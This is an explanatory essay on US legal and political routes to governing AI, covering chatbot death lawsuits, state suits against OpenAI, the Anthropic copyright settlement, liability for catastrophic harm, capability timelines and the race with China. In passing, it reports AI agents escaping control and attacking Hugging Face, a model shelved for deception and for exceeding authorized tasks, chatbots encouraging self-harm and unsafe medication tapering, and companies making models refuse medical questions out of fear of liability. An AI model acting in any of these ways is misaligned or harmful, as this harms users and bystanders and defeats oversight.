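People who have suffered harm can sue for damages, and close relatives can usually sue over a death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. To win a case like this, a family generally has to persuade a jury that each of four things is more likely true than not:

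1. The company owed its users reasonable care.
2. It was careless, or its product was defective. A design can be defective if a practical alternative, such as refusing to plan the taper, would have been safer.
3. The carelessness or defect caused the injury.
4. The injury is one that the law compensates, such as a death.

Causation is often the hardest element to prove. The parents in the epilepsy case can point to specific instructions. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and many victims were in crisis before they opened the app. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. The company responded that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

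A state attorney general can avoid much of this problem. Under consumer protection law, the state has to show that a company misled the public, but it doesn't have to connect the deception to a particular death. It can also collect a penalty for each violation, and Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled parents as a separate violation, the total could reach $1 billion.

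Once a case gets past the early motions, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, can change what a case is about. The authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 first complained about one collection of pirated books. Through discovery, they learned that the company had also downloaded more than seven million copies from two other pirate libraries, and those downloads led to the settlement.

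An attorney general can also subpoena documents before suing. OpenAI admitted to California's investigators that it had lost control of AI agents over 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

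### The suits against AI companies

Kentucky brought the first state action over an AI chatbot in early 2026, against the company behind Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)). Larger cases followed, and none of those listed here had reached trial by early December:

| Filed in 2026 | Who sued | Main claims | Most far-reaching demand |
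|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida, against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Defective product, negligence, deception | No new models without independent safety guardrails |
| October 14 | Eight states, against OpenAI | Deception about safety, misuse of children's data | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair business practices | A halt to further development |
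| November 16 | California, against OpenAI | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Court orders to remove the danger |

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but their complaints share lawyers and long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also cite the July attack on Hugging Face. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so officials from Trump's party are asking courts for limits that he has refused to impose.

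OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. In one, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). California's courts have grouped many of these cases so one judge can handle the questions they share.

Three of the four demands in the table are development limits, or close to it, which neither Congress nor any state has enacted. Judges will probably be reluctant to grant them. A court order is supposed to fit the violation the plaintiff proved, and the natural remedy for a false safety claim is an order to stop making it. The nonprofits also have to show they are entitled to sue. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, although the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that a group could count staff time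 spent responding to the conduct.

California's nuisance claim fits the break-ins better than the consumer claims do, because the victims weren't OpenAI's customers. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, and a court can order whoever created it to fix it. Public nuisance suits over products have had mixed results. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

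Officials can also use consumer protection law to demand different AI output rather than safer AI. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general accused four technology companies of deceiving consumers because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. Companies can sue too, as xAI has done over state AI laws.

### Free speech and Section 230

One of AI companies' two main defenses is the First Amendment. Courts have long protected publishers from liability for bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable, partly because the ideas in a book aren't a product.

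The best-known ruling on chatbots, by contrast, let most of a lawsuit against a developer go ahead. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

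The other defense is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another", such as a user's post. The defense looks weak because a chatbot composes its own answers, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said it doesn't cover those answers. A company could reply that the answers depend on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote.

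A company would find it awkward to rely on both defenses. Calling the answers its own expression would help its free speech claim, but Section 230 covers only other people's expression. A federal appeals court used similar logic against TikTok in 2024, in a case over videos that its algorithm had recommended to a child.

The state suits are partly designed to avoid both problems. They challenge what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. Newsroom America reports that New Mexico won $942 million from Meta this way in 2026, with a jury awarding $375 million and a judge awarding the rest.

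### Did the suits change the products?

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls to ChatGPT, and it introduced them a month later. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, about a year after Garcia's suit. The timing makes it likely that the suits mattered, but the companies were under other pressure too. Attorneys general had written to them, the FTC had opened an inquiry, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. When Character.AI announced its ban, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

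OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, the largest recent change, in August 2026, two months before the eight states sued, so their suit can't have caused it. Florida's suit and the private ones may have contributed, as may Meta's settlement that August with nearly every state, which was worth up to $18 billion and required stronger protections for children. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

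All of these changes concern how a chatbot treats young or vulnerable users, and none of them has to delay a company's next model.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware came closer to influencing the development of frontier models in 2025, without a trial or an AI law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states oversee how charities use their assets. When OpenAI sought a structure more attractive to investors, either attorney general could have sued to block it. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

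They let the restructuring go ahead on October 28, 2025, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
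- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power works like a rule on releasing models, but the people applying it sit on OpenAI's own board. They also oversee how OpenAI develops models, yet agents running on unreleased models attacked Hugging Face nine months later. Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had accepted these terms, then sued the company. His office could use the same leverage only because OpenAI was a charity that needed something from the state, a position Google and Meta have never been in.

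### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

A group of authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that summer to settle for a large payment, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) counts 482,460 works, so each is worth about $3,100 before fees and costs. The law would have allowed far more:

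| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual legal minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72 billion |

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equaled about a third of its 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to the research site Sacra. It was also more than the $1.4 billion the company took in during the quarter when it agreed to pay. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1.5 billion is about eight days of revenue. Anthropic is also paying in four installments that end in September 2027, according to the news site Silicon Canals, so the burden shrinks as the company grows.

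The settlement gives other developers a good reason to buy books rather than pirate them. Buying seven million books at $20 each would have cost $140 million, and the settlement was about 11 times that. Piracy was therefore more expensive on average than buying if the chance of having to pay was above roughly 9%, leaving aside the value of getting the books sooner. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the whole settlement (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*), so the company paid at least some of it itself.

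AI companies have much less reason to build AI differently. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The payment made piracy unprofitable, but for a company growing this fast, it was a cost of doing business.

Suits over chatbots may not reach even this amount. Copyright law sets damages per work, so the authors didn't have to prove what each copy had cost them. If juries awarded $10 million for each of 100 deaths, the total would be $1 billion, or less than six days of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. Such a company may worry more about a court order than about damages.

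### Harm that no company could pay for

Courts normally act after someone has been hurt, and each judgment binds only the parties to the case. That can be enough for a harm that happens many times, because others can learn from the first verdicts, but it doesn't work for a catastrophe that happens once.

Even if a court were certain to hold the company liable, that would deter too little if the damage exceeded what the company owns. A 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $100 billion for society, but only $20 billion for a developer worth $2 trillion, because it can't lose more than it has. A precaution costing $50 billion that removed the danger would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the shareholders. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes'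 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for liability to encourage safety before an accident happens. He would make developers liable for harm from certain dangerous activities even if they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance. If a developer had to insure against $10 billion of damage and the insurer put the yearly risk at 1%, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. Better monitoring that halved the risk would save the developer about $50 million a year.

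Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked one too large to insure. An escaped model that did $10 million of damage could then cost its developer billions. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so the plan would probably need a statute and might still face a constitutional challenge.

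Insurers may also be poor supervisors. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce the risks they cover. They also have almost no past AI claims from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and in 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A law requiring coverage that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on AI development. Legislators could avoid that by capping the required amount, as they did for nuclear plants, but the public would then bear the largest losses.

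### The cost of too much liability

Broad liability could also take useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several makers of whooping cough vaccine out of the United States, and supplies ran short. Later research found little support for the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. In 1986, Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured children without a finding of fault.

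Companies can restrict a chatbot more easily than a vaccine, and the resulting harm would be harder to see. A company that fears lawsuits over medical advice can make its model refuse medical questions. Someone who can't afford a doctor may then miss a warning that would have saved their life, but their family will almost never know to sue. The evidence on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that companies facing higher liability costs generally did more research, except where those costs were very high.

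Legislators could treat users and bystanders differently. Users benefit from a chatbot's advice, so it makes sense to hold the company liable only if it was careless or the product was defective. Hugging Face was a bystander and got nothing from the experiment that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Courts already make companies that use explosives pay for damage to neighbors even if the companies were careful. A similar rule for escaped models would not apply to ordinary chatbot answers.

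## Speed and foreign competition as limits on every route

Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI's developer took 15 months to reach a settlement, and by then the chatbots on sale were far more capable than the one her son had used. The other routes also take time, and their effects are mostly limited to the United States. Critics therefore object to every route on the grounds that AI is moving too fast for democratic politics to catch up and that foreign developers will build whatever Americans decide not to.

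### Months of politics, doublings of AI

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. They timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. The best models at the time had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

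At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The seven months from the first draft of the Great American AI Act to the new Congress in January 2027 contain nearly two doublings, so models will be able to do tasks almost four times as long by the time members can start again. The table applies the same sum to other routes:

| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
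|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's June 2026 order, from signing to reviews of leading models | 4 | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Great American AI Act, from draft to new Congress | 7 | 1.9 | 4 times |
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Garcia's suit, from filing to settlement | 15 | 4.2 | 18 times |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 | 6.1 | 69 times |
| One House term | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |

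The figures for past events are probably too high, because progress used to be slower. The horizon's growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, though the two measurements used different sets of tasks. At that rate, the horizon grew about sevenfold while California was passing SB 53 and waiting for it to take effect.

Epoch AI, a research group, also warns that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Other skills may be improving more slowly. A longer time horizon also doesn't make every law obsolete. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, applies in the same way no matter how capable the model that made the image was. Rules become outdated when they are tied to a specific technical detail, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations.

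Congress also isn't always as slow as Amodei suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency, and the Senate vote was 96–0. Seven months without an AI law therefore reflect disagreement more than slow procedure.

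### Two forecasts and one election calendar

How much these delays matter depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough that later decisions can no longer change much. One group of forecasters thinks this could happen before the next presidential election. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good at research that a developer would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

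Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The testing group estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

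A forecast that changes this much in three months could change again. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable commercial precaution, but it leaves legislators to decide how urgent the problem is without seeing that evidence. Congressional committees could subpoena it starting in January.

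Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation will take much longer, with a median estimate of 2040. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without much more compute. Davidson takes a position between them in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress after that.

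| Date | Political event | AI Futures Project | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | New Congress and most state legislatures meet | Superhuman AI researcher likely | Robots fold laundry at roughly human speed |
| January 2029 | New president and Congress take office | Over 50% chance that AI has passed every human expert (Kokotajlo) | About 20% chance |
| 2040 | Three presidential and six congressional elections have passed since 2027 | No forecast needed | Even odds of full automation |

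The value of each route changes a good deal between these forecasts:

| Route | If 2027 is decisive | If AI takes until about 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Has to move people already in office | Can build a lasting movement |
| Elections | The next federal one comes too late | Voters can replace both Congress and the president |
| Federal law | Useful only if it takes effect almost at once | Congress can pass a law, learn from it and amend it |
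| President and agencies | The quickest binding route | Useful, but a successor can undo it |
| State laws | California's and New York's will be in force; most new ones would start in 2028 | Other states can copy what works |
| Data center votes | Developers have already started building most sites for 2027 | Bans in many states could limit compute |
| Lawsuits | Subpoenas may produce evidence in time, but verdicts won't | Verdicts and appeals can change how companies behave |

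These differences affect the order in which people should do things more than whether they should do them. Suppose a campaign in the 2028 elections would be useful only if AI hadn't passed every human expert by January 2029. The campaign would keep about 80% of its value if Erdil is right and less than half if Kokotajlo is. Someone who believes Kokotajlo should put more effort into work in 2027, but would still be unwise to ignore 2028.

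A short timeline to advanced AI makes things easier for people who want looser rules, because existing policy already favors them and they would only have to block new laws for a year or so. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2040, they would need something that outlasts several elections, such as a federal limit on how strict state rules can be.

### Making law keep up

Congress can't pass a new statute every 3.6 months, but it can write one that needs revising less often. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. Each such model would start its own wait, so faster progress wouldn't make the rule obsolete the way it does a compute threshold.

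Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that such a rule would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Congress can't act that quickly, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

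Amodei also wants an agency to be able to lengthen the wait substantially. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would have to write that discretion into the statute. Congress gave the attorney general similar discretion over new drugs in 1984, because chemists were avoiding bans by slightly altering forbidden molecules. The attorney general can temporarily ban a new drug after 30 days' notice, without new legislation. In 2018 officials used this power to ban nearly all chemical relatives of fentanyl at once, and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025. Scientists objected that it would hinder research on substances that might be harmless or even useful. A broad AI rule would hinder harmless and useful AI research in the same way.

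Emergency powers are faster still. In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. China had grounded the plane two days earlier. Although the American agency had the power to act, it had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification and was slow to accept that the design was at fault.

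Officials can ground a plane, but they can't recall a model once thieves have copied its weights. An emergency power over AI therefore has to cover models that companies are still using only internally, as the FRONTIER Act's would. All these remedies also move decisions from Congress to officials, who may use their discretion to loosen a rule. Congress could guard against this by setting a minimum, such as a 60-day wait that an agency may lengthen but not shorten.

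### Is AI's course already fixed?

A more radical objection is that no law, however quickly it passes, can change where a technology ends up. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made this case in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

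Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues conclude that nature largely determines the order in which people discover technologies. They add that someone will always develop a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, because whoever refuses it falls behind.

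They also answer the counterexamples. Americans could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, and from human cloning because it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They think nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, are a better comparison for AI.

The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of their argument, but it supports the argument less than they suggest. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Treaties, security guarantees and controls on nuclear material strongly affected how far the bomb spread, though they didn't prevent its invention.

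Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. So even if full automation is inevitable, politics could still influence whether it comes in 2027 or 2040, and whether developers have learned to control it by then. Luke Drago, who runs another AI startup, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. This matters for safeguards, which are worth far more if they arrive before a dangerous model than after it.

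### What Americans have held back before

In 1971 Congress ended the American supersonic airliner program, in which Boeing was developing the plane and the government was paying about 90% of the cost. Opponents objected to the expense, the sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. Supporters warned that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would take the market. The House narrowly voted against further funding in March, and the Senate did the same on March 24, 51–46. The House voted for funding in May, but the Senate rejected it again, 58–37.

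The foreign rivals built their supersonic airliners but gained little. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which lost money for years, and the Soviet version carried passengers for less than a year. Congress could stop the American plane by refusing to fund it, but it lacks that power over frontier AI, which private investors fund. An AI lead is also likely to be worth much more than a lead in supersonic travel.

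No single vote caused nuclear power's decline. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but they placed no new orders for almost three decades after 1978 and canceled more than 100 earlier ones. High interest rates, cost overruns and slower growth in electricity demand had hurt the industry before the Three Mile Island accident, and stricter safety rules then raised costs further. Local officials could also stop a plant. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, New York, voted 15–1 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant. The utility finished the plant for more than $5 billion but never opened it commercially.

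France kept building nuclear reactors while the United States stopped, so American opposition changed only the American energy supply. A local veto is also much weaker against AI than against a reactor, because a company can train a model in one place and run it in another, while a reactor stays where it is built.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some genetic research in the 1970s instead of banning it. Harvard wanted a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and residents feared that new germs might escape. On July 7, 1976, the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. A board of residents with no stake in the research questioned scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. In February 1977, the council passed an ordinance setting rules for the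 research. The rules didn't drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved into the city in 1982, and Cambridge became a world center for the field.

The Cambridge pause lasted seven months, the same as the time between the draft of the Great American AI Act and the start of the new Congress. It worked partly because biologists had already agreed to a voluntary moratorium in 1974, and because the council's decision covered the laboratories that worried its residents. A city could question AI developers in the same way, but the models its residents worried about would usually be running elsewhere.

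### Can a company hold back?

Competition still leaves leading developers some room to hold back a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that the model had reportedly shown more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

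The decision seems to have done OpenAI little harm. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news of the shelving, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A company can therefore skip one release without falling far behind when it has another model coming soon. The case is little evidence of whether a company could hold back for a year while rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI's main competitors were also under pressure to slow down that autumn, so it risked less by holding back.

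Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and it promised to wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. Lifland puts the training delay at six weeks but estimates that it set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it, delaying the main milestones by about two and four weeks.

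Amodei argues that restraint can also help a company compete. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may work for practices that delay a company by a few weeks. But Anthropic started selling shares to the public on November 19, so many more owners could now lose money from a longer delay.

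### The race with China

Even if every American company held back, Chinese companies could carry on. Amodei wrote in June that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If that is right, a country that slowed down alone could lose the ability to defend itself, and its safety rules would not protect anyone from its rival's models.

The argument from foreign competition is much stronger for a small country than for the United States. A Danish law on frontier models would affect very few developers. An American law would reach most of the computers that train these models, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest public ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China 15%, although the dataset covered only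 a fraction of the world's total. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and lagged meaningfully only in compute.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. At the current pace of progress, that is about two doublings. The lead gives a rough limit on how long the United States could slow down alone without falling behind:

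| Proposed slowdown | Likely delay | Compared with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | 2 to 4 weeks | Fits easily |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | Fits, but uses up much of the lead |
| The extra time Amodei wants for safety research | 1 to 2 years | Needs a longer lead or China's cooperation |
| The slowdown Lifland wants | Many years | Needs an agreement with China |

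On these numbers, the race with China is a good argument against a long American pause but a poor one against testing models before release or making companies wait a few weeks. The limit is approximate, because the lead might not shrink by a month for every month of delay. Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, so they would have less to copy if American companies released new models more slowly. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

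Faster American progress can help China too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Better security at AI developers would therefore protect the American lead without requiring faster development.

Anthropic thinks the United States could extend its lead by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. According to The Decoder, it hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would be enough for the extra year or two Amodei wants. But Anthropic would also profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Trump has instead loosened chip controls by allowing H200 sales to China. Officials who cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate American companies have to explain why those sales are acceptable in the same race.

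China's stated policy suggests that it will accept some limits on AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Those assessments largely concern political content, but they show that Beijing is willing to delay products. Its 2025 safety framework lists loss of control over AI among the risks, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. But China also wants rapid growth, and in August 2025 it set a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

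*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, September 2026) noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. However, the White House took steps around Xi's visit that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Public statements are weak evidence of what China would accept, since it is easy to favor safety in a speech. But a hotline would give both governments some practice in exchanging information.

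### What a pause would require

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In a December 6 post, he said he would be open to a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, Newsweek reported. He rated the odds of China joining as "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

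He considers it more realistic that democracies would slow their own companies through regulation while using export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation to slow China. In this scenario, China would also limit its own development, because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. This is plausible, but a government may fear losing a war more than it fears losing control of AI.

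Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. His plan risks part of the American lead on a pause that China might ignore. Amodei's plan avoids that risk, but it makes an American pause depend on the Chinese government, which Americans can't vote out, and the controls meant to slow China could make it less willing to agree. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both told Patel that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it expects to need a treaty.

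A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71–26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with only 48 senators in favor. New START took effect about 21 months after negotiations began, which is enough time for almost six doublings at AI's current pace. A president could make an executive agreement with China much faster and without a Senate vote, but the next president could abandon it.
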